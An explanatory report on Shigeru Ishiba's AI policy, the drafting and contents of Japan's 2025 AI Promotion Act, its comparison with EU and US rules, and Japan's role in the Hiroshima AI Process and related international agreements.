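# Shigeru Ishiba's government and Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act

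## Ishiba's government and what he said about AI

Shigeru Ishiba was Prime Minister of Japan from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025. His government wrote Japan's first law on artificial intelligence, the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025). The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. The Act promotes AI research and use, creates a headquarters made up of all ministers and led by the Prime Minister, and contains no penalties. Japanese officials usually call it the AI Act, a name that elsewhere means the European Union's much stricter law. In November 2026, a government working group outlined an amendment that would add duties and penalties for providers of advanced AI.

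Ishiba represents Tottori, a rural prefecture on the Sea of Japan, and entered the Diet in 1986. He had served as defence minister and agriculture minister, and in 2014 he became the first minister for regional revitalization, the government's programme for areas with shrinking populations. His Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed with a smaller partner, Komeito. The two parties lost their majority in the House of Representatives, the lower house, in an early election on 27 October 2024, so from his first month in office Ishiba needed opposition votes to pass bills.

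### The AI policy he inherited

In October 2024 Japan had a good deal of AI policy but no AI statute. Its AI-specific rules were what lawyers call soft law, meaning guidelines and recommendations that a company may ignore without punishment. The most important were a set of guidelines for AI businesses that two ministries published in 2024 and continued to update. Binding legislation, or hard law, applied to AI through older statutes, such as those on medical devices and personal data.

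Japan's soft law relied on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan also set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 to develop ways of evaluating AI safety.

The idea of an AI law predated Ishiba's government, which took over work already in progress. An expert panel, the AI Strategy Council, had advised the government since 2023 under Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. In August 2024, while Fumio Kishida was still Prime Minister, a second group under the Council began meeting to work out what a system of AI rules should look like.

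### His statements, October 2024 to September 2025

Ishiba said little about AI in his first policy speech to the Diet, on 4 October 2024. Ishiba (2024) promised better conditions for AI research, development and use, and a stronger government role in coordinating AI policy, but did not announce an AI law. The speech's main domestic theme was "Regional Revitalization 2.0", a relaunch of the programme he had run ten years earlier, and he singled out blockchain as the new technology for it.

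On 11 November, the day the Diet re-elected him to lead a minority government, Ishiba (2024), in *Press Conference by Prime Minister Ishiba*, announced more than 10 trillion yen of public support for the AI and semiconductor industries. In his second policy speech, on 29 November, Ishiba (2024) repeated the figure and listed AI first among strategic fields, ahead of quantum technology and fusion power. Until then, he had publicly treated AI almost entirely as an industry to invest in.

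Ishiba gave his fullest early statement on AI on 26 December 2024, near the end of a half-hour meeting at the Prime Minister's Office, where the AI Strategy Council and its research group met to approve an interim report on AI rules. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he started with labour. He called AI a trump card for solving social problems, and gave the examples of self-driving vehicles and robots that can move in ways as complex as a person's, for regions and factories that cannot find workers.

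Ishiba then said that AI carried various risks, and told his ministers to submit a bill to the Diet soon that would both speed up innovation and address those risks. He would set up a headquarters of all ministers. The government would write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, encourage companies to follow them, investigate malicious cases, and collect information from AI developers. These instructions already included most of the later Act's mechanisms. He said the aim was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to research, develop and deploy AI, with rules that other countries could take as a model.

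The experts at the meeting disagreed about how strict the law should be. One member wanted strict legislation against AI-enabled fraud on consumers. Another preferred to start with soft law and consider hard law industry by industry, only for risks that existing rules could not cover. A third thought the contrast between a hard-law Europe and a soft-law America was out of date. Matsuo said in closing that the proposal avoided a simple choice between the two by using soft law where it was enough and giving the government some power to investigate and to ask companies for information. Ishiba's remarks fit this approach. He talked about encouraging companies to comply and did not mention punishing them.

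A month later, AI was part of the regional programme. In *Policy Speech by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru to the 217th Session*, delivered at the opening of the year's main Diet session on 24 January 2025, Ishiba (2025) warned that the working-age population would shrink by almost 15 million people, more than a fifth, over twenty years. To keep small communities comfortable to live in, he wanted government and business to use AI and digital technology for everyday services. He mentioned self-driving transport, medical records shared between hospitals, and online treatment for people who live far from a hospital.

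In the same speech, Ishiba promised two bills. One, which became the AI Promotion Act, would balance faster AI innovation with the ability to respond to risks. The other would help attract more than 50 trillion yen of investment in AI and chips. On 20 February, he told ministers that networks linking AI and data centres were part of the infrastructure that would support Regional Revitalization 2.0, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Meeting on Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform* (2025).

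The AI bill passed on 28 May, and Ishiba met the AI Strategy Council again on 2 June. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), he called that day a starting point and said that implementing the law was what now mattered. He wanted a national AI plan by winter, and asked that it set out a vision, in terms anyone could follow, of how life would change, especially in the countryside. He also asked for measures to strengthen "physical AI", the combination of AI with robots, because he thought Japan was competitive in it and because robots ease labour shortages.

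A council member had made the economic argument for this a few minutes earlier. American employers were already advertising fewer white-collar jobs, especially in programming, the member said, whereas Japan was short of workers and so stood to gain more than anyone from generative AI. (The same member praised Ishiba for recently attending a lecture on AI.) The argument is reasonable for the regions and for factories, but it applies less clearly to Japan's own office workers, whom Ishiba did not discuss.

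Ishiba made his last major statement on AI on 12 September 2025, five days after announcing his resignation, at the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, the body of all ministers that the Act created. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), he gave ministers four principles for the national plan: use AI, create AI, make AI more trustworthy, and work alongside AI. He put use first because he expected that applying AI to real problems would improve its performance and lead to more development inside Japan. He therefore wanted the government to be an early user and to reform regulations in advance, on the assumption that AI would be in use. By "create" he meant the ability to develop models and robots in Japan, together with the data centres, electricity and communications they need.

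### The risks he named

Ishiba named fairly few dangers. In December he spoke of malicious cases and disinformation. In June he mentioned disinformation again and said that where AI had violated people's rights or interests, the state would have to investigate and, if necessary, guide and advise the company. In September he warned against using AI for improper purposes or by improper methods, again because it could harm people's rights. He also said that AI would greatly change jobs and industry, and asked for work on institutions that would let people be happy in such a society.

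Ishiba also raised security, though mostly as a reason to hurry. "AI is very crucial in terms of security," he told the September meeting, in the translation The Japan Times printed, then went straight on to the global race and the need for prompt support. According to the minutes, he called for a counter-offensive. He was worried that Japan might fall behind in a technology that matters for defence.

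Ishiba did not speak of humans losing control of AI in the three policy speeches or in his recorded remarks at the three AI meetings. He used these prepared statements to set the direction of policy. They do not include his answers to questions in Diet committees.

At the September meeting Seiichiro Murakami, Ishiba's minister for internal affairs, said that AI was advancing at extraordinary speed and that people had raised concerns about military use abroad and the possibility that humans might become unable to control AI. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies thoroughly and bring in experts before it settled the plan. His remark was brief, and he relayed others' concerns without making a forecast of his own. Ishiba, who spoke last, did not address them.

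The other ministers spoke only about harms that had already happened or uses they wanted. The defence minister, Gen Nakatani, said that AI now decides the course of battles and that his ministry was adopting it for identifying targets and command. The minister for children's policy, Junko Mihara, brought up sexual deepfakes of children. The head of the public safety commission reported that someone had used AI to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

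### Kiuchi, Taira and the Digital Agency

Minoru Kiuchi was one of two ministers who did most of the government's work on AI. He was minister for science and technology policy when Ishiba put him in charge of the bill, and in September 2025 he became the first minister formally responsible for AI. He was also responsible for economic security, space and intellectual property. In The Science News' *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025), Kiuchi called the coming year extremely critical and said that a plan and guidelines would not be enough without a proper budget.

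Kiuchi was more specific about risks than the Prime Minister. He told the same outlet that officials had begun looking into sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring without waiting for the new headquarters. His 30 July slides, *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (Kiuchi, 2025), listed more sophisticated crime and cyberattacks, leaks of confidential information, social unrest from false information, copyright infringement, and effects on education and jobs, but again not loss of control.

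Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, handled the government's own use of AI and was also responsible for cybersecurity and regulatory reform. In his written statement for the December 2024 meeting, he recalled that an LDP project team had aimed to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world, a slogan very close to the goal Ishiba adopted that morning. He also reported that the Digital Agency was working with the police to build a prototype AI for analysis, and he promised guidelines for government use of AI by spring.

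The guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI arrived a little late. Taira's deputy, Yasushi Hosaka, told the June meeting that the agency had issued it on 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed. All of the agency's staff had had access to a secure generative AI system since 7 May. The agency planned to find out which tasks the system was good for and then extend it to other ministries.

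### Chips, models and electricity

Ishiba's government planned funding for AI and semiconductors before the AI Promotion Act existed. The Japan Times (2024) put the November 2024 plan at about $65 billion and reported that bills to support mass production of next-generation chips would follow. The cabinet approved the plan on 22 November as part of a wider economic package, according to the OECD's entry for the *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026). The plan covers seven years, to the end of fiscal 2030.

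*令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (Terakawa, 2025), by an official at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), divides the sum into about 6 trillion yen of budget money and 4 trillion yen of financial support. The budget money comes from the general budget, an energy account that draws on climate-transition bonds, and the state's investment and loan account. The government planned to run the budget money through a new special account to keep the bookkeeping clear. In return, it hoped for about 50 trillion yen of public and private investment.

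Most of the money was for chips. In Terakawa's bureau, semiconductors took more than nine-tenths of a digital budget of roughly 2 trillion yen. METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の現状と今後* (2024) lists 38.1 billion yen for generative AI models and 920 billion yen for a single chip company, Rapidus. Rapidus was building a factory in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometre chips, using technology it was developing with IBM. No one in Japan yet produced chips of that generation.

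Research grants alone could not carry Rapidus into mass production, so the second of Ishiba's January bills provided for other financial support. The cabinet approved it in February 2025 and it became law the same year. It lets the government choose a maker of next-generation chips through an open call, for which Rapidus was the obvious candidate. A state body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, can then take a stake in the chosen company with cash or equipment and guarantee its debts. For AI, the law also lets the agency guarantee loans to firms that install powerful computing equipment and buy their bonds.

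The government supported Japanese AI models through a METI programme called GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), which began before Ishiba took office. It pays part of developers' computing costs for training models. Ten developers took part in the first round, from February to August 2024, and more than 300 people gained experience of building a model. One team trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch, which METI said did better in Japanese than OpenAI's GPT-4o. The second round began in October 2024 with twenty developers and narrower aims, such as drug discovery, animation and self-driving. It covered two-thirds of the costs for small companies and half for large ones.

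Ishiba also welcomed the American competition. On 3 February 2025 he met Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Masayoshi Son, head of the technology investor SoftBank (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman*, 2025). The two had just agreed on a joint venture, SB OpenAI Japan, to sell AI services to large companies. SoftBank would be its first customer, paying around $3 billion a year. Japan Today quoted Ishiba as promising to "strengthen collaboration between Japan and the United States on artificial intelligence".

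Ishiba made his promise just after the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had drawn worldwide attention, and the promise reads as taking a side. Taira came closer to explaining why at the September meeting. Without naming a company or country, he told his colleagues that it matters a great deal where an AI was born and grew up, and that Japan should work with countries that share its values.

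Mok and Tong (2025), in *Japan’s Pragmatic Model for AI Governance*, saw the Altman meeting as part of a hybrid of European-style regulation and American technology. Their view of the American role holds up well, but the comparison with European regulation was more plausible in March 2025, when they wrote, than after the Diet passed a law without penalties.

In his first speech, Ishiba spoke of sharply rising electricity demand in the age of AI and proposed to meet it with energy saving, nuclear power and renewables such as geothermal. The Seventh Strategic Energy Plan, which his cabinet adopted in February 2025, projects that data centres and chip factories will push demand up. On 21 April Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, came to press for more electricity supply. Huang told reporters afterwards that Japan was well placed in AI because of its robotics and manufacturing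 but would have to build new energy infrastructure, Fortune reported.

In his speech of 29 November 2024, Ishiba described factories and data centres moving to the regions to be near offshore wind, geothermal and nuclear power, and he counted this as regional revitalization. In October, a METI expert group had similarly recommended steering large AI data centres to places that have power lines or will soon get them.

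## How the AI Promotion Act was written and what it requires

The group that began work on AI rules under Kishida, formally the AI Institutional Research Group, first met on 2 August 2024 to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. Its fourteen members, chaired by Matsuo, included academics, lawyers, industry representatives, a consumer adviser and the head of AISI. According to the Cabinet Office, the group heard fifteen witnesses in three more sessions, the last on 12 September. They included Google, Microsoft and Meta, the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks, a bank, a parcel delivery company and the city of Kobe, which had passed its own AI ordinance that March. The group heard no organisation of authors, artists or performers, and members of the public later complained about this.

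The group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft report. Kiuchi told the Strategy Council the following June that the government had based the bill on the group's report, according to the Cabinet Office minutes, but officials had already outlined the bill in November 2024. They did so in a Cabinet Office paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the cabinet. The paper had the same main parts as the later Act: general provisions, basic measures, a national strategy and a headquarters, with placeholders for the names of the last two. It had no chapter on penalties. Ishiba told his ministers to submit a bill on 26 December. A second Cabinet Office paper, from January 2025, explained the bill article by article, and its first ten articles have the same subjects and numbers as those of the Act.

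### The public consultation

The government asked for comments on the draft report from 27 December to 23 January, while officials were still drafting the bill. It received 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations, according to the Cabinet Office.

The two groups wanted nearly opposite things. Many individuals asked for a law with penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data, and watermarks or similar rules against deepfakes. Almost a quarter of their comments concerned the draft's section on whether to use legislation or soft law. Companies mostly worried that investigations would burden them or expose trade secrets, and that Japanese rules would differ from foreign ones. Some organisations agreed with the individuals. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted developers to keep records of the works they train on and to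 label AI-generated content, and the newspaper publishers' association also asked for a duty to disclose training data. Because respondents chose to take part, the numbers are a poor guide to general opinion, though they do show who felt strongly.

The comments changed little. Officials answered most with a stock sentence saying they would treat the comment as reference for future policy. They added some examples of what government guidelines might contain, and a note that some countries require labels on AI content. On 4 February 2025 the secretariat told the experts that none of the revisions altered the substance, according to the minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The experts approved the final report that day without objection. One expert said, however, that regulation and innovation need not conflict, and that where they do, the state's duty to protect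 life, property and rights may outweigh short-term innovation.

### The case for a light law

The experts began with the problems that Japan used AI much less than other countries and that its public distrusted the technology. In Japan, 9.1% of individuals had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

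The experts noted that the 77% put Japan in the middle of the 17 countries. The government's outline of the bill, 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, compared Japan only with the United States (67%), Germany (65%) and China (56%), which made Japan look unusually keen on regulation. The respondents also may not have wanted the kind of law they got. In another survey the experts cited, the most common request to government, from 66% of respondents, was for stronger legal measures against AI misuse and crime.

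Supporters of a light law argued that existing laws already deal with most harms from AI, and that Japanese companies obey rules so carefully that new ones could discourage them from developing and using AI. They concluded that the state should use binding rules only for problems that companies cannot be expected to solve voluntarily.

For the first step, the experts drew up a table of fourteen risks and the main laws that apply to each. They pointed to real cases that fell under existing offences: putting celebrities' faces on pornographic videos (defamation and copyright infringement), writing a computer virus with generative AI, and using AI to invent a woman and cheat people out of money. These cases are convincing evidence for deliberate crimes, but weaker for harms that nobody intends. Where an AI system gives a user false information, for example, the table lists the Civil Code's rules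 on torts and contracts, which means the user has to sue. One member of the public objected that Japanese victims rarely do, partly because of the cost.

One row of the table, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists the applicable laws as "none". AGI means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. The risk given in that row is that humans lose control of AGI and society is thrown into confusion.

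The December draft also listed "none" for a second risk, harmful relationships between people and AI. Its example was a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI system, despairs of life and dies by suicide. A member of the public suggested listing the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, and officials added it. But that law mainly organises public prevention policy and has no rules on how companies should design a chatbot, so adding it did little to address the risk. JEITA, the electronics industry's association, had suggested that any new legislation should concentrate on the two risks marked "none". The experts did not adopt this suggestion. They warned that large groups of connected AI systems might one day behave unexpectedly and disrupt society, but left this to existing frameworks for the time being.

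The second step, about careful Japanese companies, has a bigger problem. The experts' only evidence for it was that Japanese firms are generally thought to be law-abiding. JEITA, whose own members this description favoured, argued that the character of domestic firms should not decide the matter because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people use in Japan. SoftBank went further and warned that some foreign operators might weigh penalties against profits and move into grey areas. The experts themselves wrote that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI used in Japan and that rules should clearly cover them. If Japanese firms are as careful as the experts thought, that is a reason to avoid vague or excessive rules at home, but it is little evidence that an American or Chinese developer will follow a voluntary guideline.

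The third step depends on knowing which problems voluntary effort cannot solve. An association of financial companies asked for specifics, and officials gave it the standard reply. The experts suggested that a law can discipline companies to some extent merely by stating their duties, even without penalties, and this idea explains much of the final Act. They also wanted a legal basis for a central headquarters and for asking Japanese and foreign companies to provide information.

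### Passage through the Diet

The cabinet submitted the bill to the House of Representatives on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence-Related*. The coalition needed opposition votes in that chamber. The House of Councillors, the upper house, gave the bill final approval by majority vote on 28 May, as reported in The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

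The Cabinet Committee in each house examined the bill and attached a supplementary resolution. These resolutions are not legally binding, but they record what legislators expected of the government, which went well beyond what the bill contained. The lower house committee's fifteen points, dated 24 April and published by the Cabinet Office, include a call for research on AI alignment, which the committee defined as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The committee also wanted strict policing of deepfake pornography, especially of children, and support for generative AI built on Japanese-language models. It told the government not to demand too much disclosure from companies, but also to work out effective measures against those that ignore official guidance on serious risks. It said the government should consider regulation in proportion to the risk if new risks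 appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

The Cabinet Office text shows that the upper house committee kept most of this on 27 May and expanded the list to twenty points. The committee asked the government to analyse AI's effect on jobs and to avoid using AI as an easy excuse for cutting staff. It also said data centre operators should tell local residents about matters such as waste heat and blocked sunlight. It broadened the point on companies that ignore guidance by dropping the explicit limit to serious risks and adding foreign operators. Legislators in both houses had evidently noticed that the bill gave the government no way to respond if a company refused to follow guidance.

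The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The remaining provisions, on the national plan and the headquarters, took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

### What the Act contains

The Act has 28 articles, most of them addressed to the state. It resembles Japan's "basic acts", which set out the aims of a policy and create an organisation to pursue them. The definition in Article 2 is broad enough to include both a spam filter and a frontier model. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), it covers technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and the information systems that use it.

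Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive, and treat AI as important for national security. Policy should cover everything from basic research to everyday use. The fourth paragraph recognises that AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways could help people commit crimes, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and it calls for transparency and other necessary measures. The last paragraph says that Japan should try to lead international cooperation.

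Under Articles 4 to 8, the national government must make and carry out AI policy and use AI in its own administration, and local governments must make policies suited to their areas. Universities and other research bodies are to "endeavor" to do research, train people and cooperate with government measures. Citizens are to endeavor to learn about AI and cooperate too.

Article 7, on businesses, is stricter. It applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in business, so it covers a shop with a chatbot as well as the company that trained the model. Businesses should endeavour to use AI actively, but they "must cooperate" with the measures of national and local governments. No other private group has a duty in those terms, and the Cabinet Office repeats it in its one-page summary of the Act. The duty's practical effect is less clear, because the Act does not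 say what a company has to hand over, how quickly, or what happens if it declines. The experts had wanted foreign companies explicitly covered, but Article 7 does not mention them, though it is wide enough to include them.

**Support (Articles 10 to 12, 14, 15 and 17).** The state is to provide the necessary legislation and money, fund research, share computing facilities and datasets, train specialists, teach the public about AI and take part in making international norms.

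Under Article 13, the state must issue guidelines in keeping with international norms, but the Act does not require anyone to follow them. The experts, who had the Hiroshima AI Process in mind, suggested that the state might use the guidelines to ask developers to reduce inappropriate outputs, share information about their systems' functions and risks, and support suitable transparency about training data.

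**Investigation and advice (Article 16).** The state is to collect information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and consider how to respond. It can then give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The experts had recommended investigating serious problems that had occurred and ones that looked likely. Article 16 mentions only actual infringements, although its general reference to other research could cover likely ones too. The article gives officials no right to enter premises or compel answers.

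Article 16 does not mention naming offending companies, although some commentaries describe it as a power to do so. The closest it comes is the power to provide information to companies "and other people". The experts had also recommended telling the public what an investigation found, which might sometimes mean identifying a company. A ministry could perhaps publish a name on this basis, but naming would be an awkward substitute for a sanction because the Act has no test for when a ministry may do it and gives the company no procedure for objecting.

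Under Article 18, the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the national AI Basic Plan, and the Prime Minister takes it to the cabinet for a decision and must then publish it. Articles 19 to 28 cover the headquarters itself, which the Prime Minister leads with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the AI minister as deputies. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies, and it can ask anyone else, including companies, for cooperation where it finds this particularly necessary. These provisions are the most solid part of the Act because they give one body the job of coordinating ministries that had each handled AI separately.

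A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if necessary, but it sets no deadline.

The Act bans no uses of AI, sets no risk classes, requires no licences or registration, and imposes no fines. It gives the government no power to order a company to change or withdraw a system. It does not create an independent regulator or mention AISI. Companies still face the penalties in older laws.

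### Comparison with the EU and the United States

The experts reviewed foreign rules before recommending a Japanese law. The table compares the Act with the main EU law and several American measures, two of which came after their review or were not part of it. Some of the thresholds are given in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Measure | Who is bound | To what | Sanction |
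|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Cooperate with government measures | None |
| EU: AI Act (2024) | Mainly providers and professional users of AI in the EU, including many foreign companies | Avoid banned practices; meet further duties that depend on the system's risk | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and lower maximums for other breaches |
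| US: federal executive order (2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of potentially dual-use models above 10^26 FLOP | Report on training and development to the government | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| US: federal Take It Down Act (2025) | People who post intimate images without consent, and online platforms | Do not publish such images, including deepfakes; platforms must remove them on request | Prison or fines for people; civil enforcement against platforms |
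| California: SB 53 (2025) | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety frameworks; report critical safety incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |

Japan and the EU differ, for example, in how they regulate hiring software. The EU law classes AI that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so the provider has to assess it before putting it on the market. The Japanese experts also worried about unsuitable AI screening of applicants, but recommended that the government study the problem and consider countermeasures. The Act allows officials to do that and to advise the companies involved. Employment and privacy laws still apply.

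For now, though, the two laws differ less in practice than in their wording. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The postponement does not remove the EU's existing bans or its separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

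Those rules require providers to document their models and disclose information about training data. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Japanese experts doubted that size was the right test, because smaller models were becoming highly capable. Google and Japan's AI Governance Association agreed with them. JEITA preferred to match foreign thresholds, since companies that sell abroad have to meet those anyway. The Act has no threshold, and none of its duties require one.

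American policy changed while the Japanese experts were finishing their report. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered a review of the measures taken under it and a new action plan. Microsoft pointed out the revocation in its consultation comments, and officials updated the text. The United States had no general AI statute to replace the order when the Diet voted in May. Japan's Act was in one sense more ambitious than American policy, because it at least gave the government a permanent organisation and a legal duty to have a plan. The United States could be tougher on specific harms. The Take It Down Act, which became law nine days before Japan's Act passed, made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Japan's Diet committees asked for stricter enforcement of existing laws.

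## International cooperation on AI under Ishiba

The AI Promotion Act takes much of its content from international documents. Article 13 bases the government's guidelines on international norms, and Article 17 has the state take part in making those norms. Japan had already helped write the main ones. It championed the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019, and it chaired the G7 in 2023, when the Hiroshima AI Process produced its code of conduct. Two ministries then drew on both for their guidelines for AI businesses, which consist mostly of standards that Japan had negotiated internationally.

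The experts who prepared the Act wanted Japanese and foreign standards to be compatible partly for commercial reasons. Their interim report of February 2025, published by the Cabinet Office, noted that people in Japan use AI services from all over the world and that Japanese firms sell theirs to foreign customers. Compatible standards make both easier. However, the G7 code and any guideline based on it are voluntary, so somebody has to check whether companies follow them.

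### Company reports to the OECD

G7 ministers agreed in March 2024 to create a way of monitoring the code. Governments settled the final questionnaire that December, two months after Ishiba took office, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD launched the system on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the 39 questions an organisation answers to show how it carries them out. The questions cover seven areas: how the organisation identifies risks; how it manages them and keeps its systems secure; what it publishes about those systems; how it governs itself and handles incidents; how it labels AI-generated content; its safety research; and its work for the wider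 public good. Any developer or deployer of advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. It warns readers that it does not review or verify the contents, and that a listing does not certify a company's compliance with the code. Companies that do not report face no consequences.

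By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. Those 16 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and six Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing from the list. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year France chaired the G7, which suggests that a host government can persuade companies to report.

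When the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Six months later, fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had both reported in 2025, were among those without one.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives a fairly positive summary of the first 20 reports. Companies combined measurements with expert judgement to assess risk, and those with the most capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had made much progress on watermarks or other technical proof of where content came from. Several said that filling in the form had prompted discussion between their legal, technical and management staff, which may be its most reliable benefit so far.

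Bogen and her co-authors read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved, and were more critical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one concentrated on its models, which made the reports hard to compare. Many did not distinguish current practices from plans. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. This was partly because many of the framework's questions asked only whether an organisation did something. Bogen and her co-authors also found it unclear who the reports were for. Corporate customers, researchers and policymakers could all use them, but about half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail.

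Version 2.0 has a simpler structure and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026) calls it an improvement but argues that reporting frameworks should make companies link each risk they face to the measures that address it. Otherwise, a company can describe its risk management process without naming any risks.

Better comparison is also the least popular idea among participants. They told the OECD that they strongly objected to any ranking because it could punish honest companies and discourage others. That is a fair worry about a voluntary scheme, but without better comparison, a company with good practices gets little credit for them and has less reason to bother.

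### The Friends Group

Japan also extended the Hiroshima process beyond the G7 through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the "spirit" of the process. It began with 49 members in May 2024 and had 55 by December, when Ishiba told his AI advisers that he would use the group to promote Japan's new AI system to the world, according to the Cabinet Office.

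The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Officials from about 40 countries and regions attended, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025) from NICT, Japan's state research institute for communications technology. Ishiba opened the meeting with a video message thanking the members and stressing international cooperation on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the standard phrase of the process. The members compared their AI policies and discussed what they wanted from global governance. Japan also launched a Partners' Community of 16 companies and other organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the World Bank, partly to get more reports from companies, according to the communications ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025).

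Only three more countries joined between that meeting and the end of October 2025, bringing the group to 57 countries and one region, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). The group grew faster after Ishiba left office. It had 66 members by its second meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, and the Partners' Community had grown to 38, the ministry reported in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Thirty-four members, about half, took part in the meeting and agreed on an action plan for the coming year, which is also voluntary.

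A country gives up nothing by joining, so the membership figure measures goodwill more than policy. The group is still useful to Japan because it gives members, most of which had no part in the G7 talks that produced the code, a regular way to discuss it.

### Paris and the Council of Europe treaty

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, just after Ishiba returned from Washington. He did not attend, but Japan signed the closing statement, as did China, India and France. The statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and sustainable for people and the planet. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries on the day, and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) reported 61 three days later.

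The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. US Vice President J.D. Vance wanted international regulation that fosters AI technology "rather than strangles it", VOV World (2025) reported. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Japan signed, although it had much in common with the American position, since its own AI bill was also meant to avoid stifling the technology. But the statement was not binding, and staying out would have been awkward for a country that presented itself as a builder of international consensus. The statement also covered only civil uses of AI, so it did not affect defence policy.

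Japan and Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in Paris on 11 February, a potentially weightier commitment for Japan. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opens some of its treaties to other countries. The Council of Europe (2025) calls this one the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Hisashi Matsumoto, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, spoke for Japan at the event, according to the Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025).

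The convention obliges a state to make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state must have AI systems assessed for risks to these, tell people where appropriate that they are dealing with a machine, and give people a way to complain if an AI system has seriously affected their rights. It must also address the risks created by other companies, but it can do so by "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's rules to them directly. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

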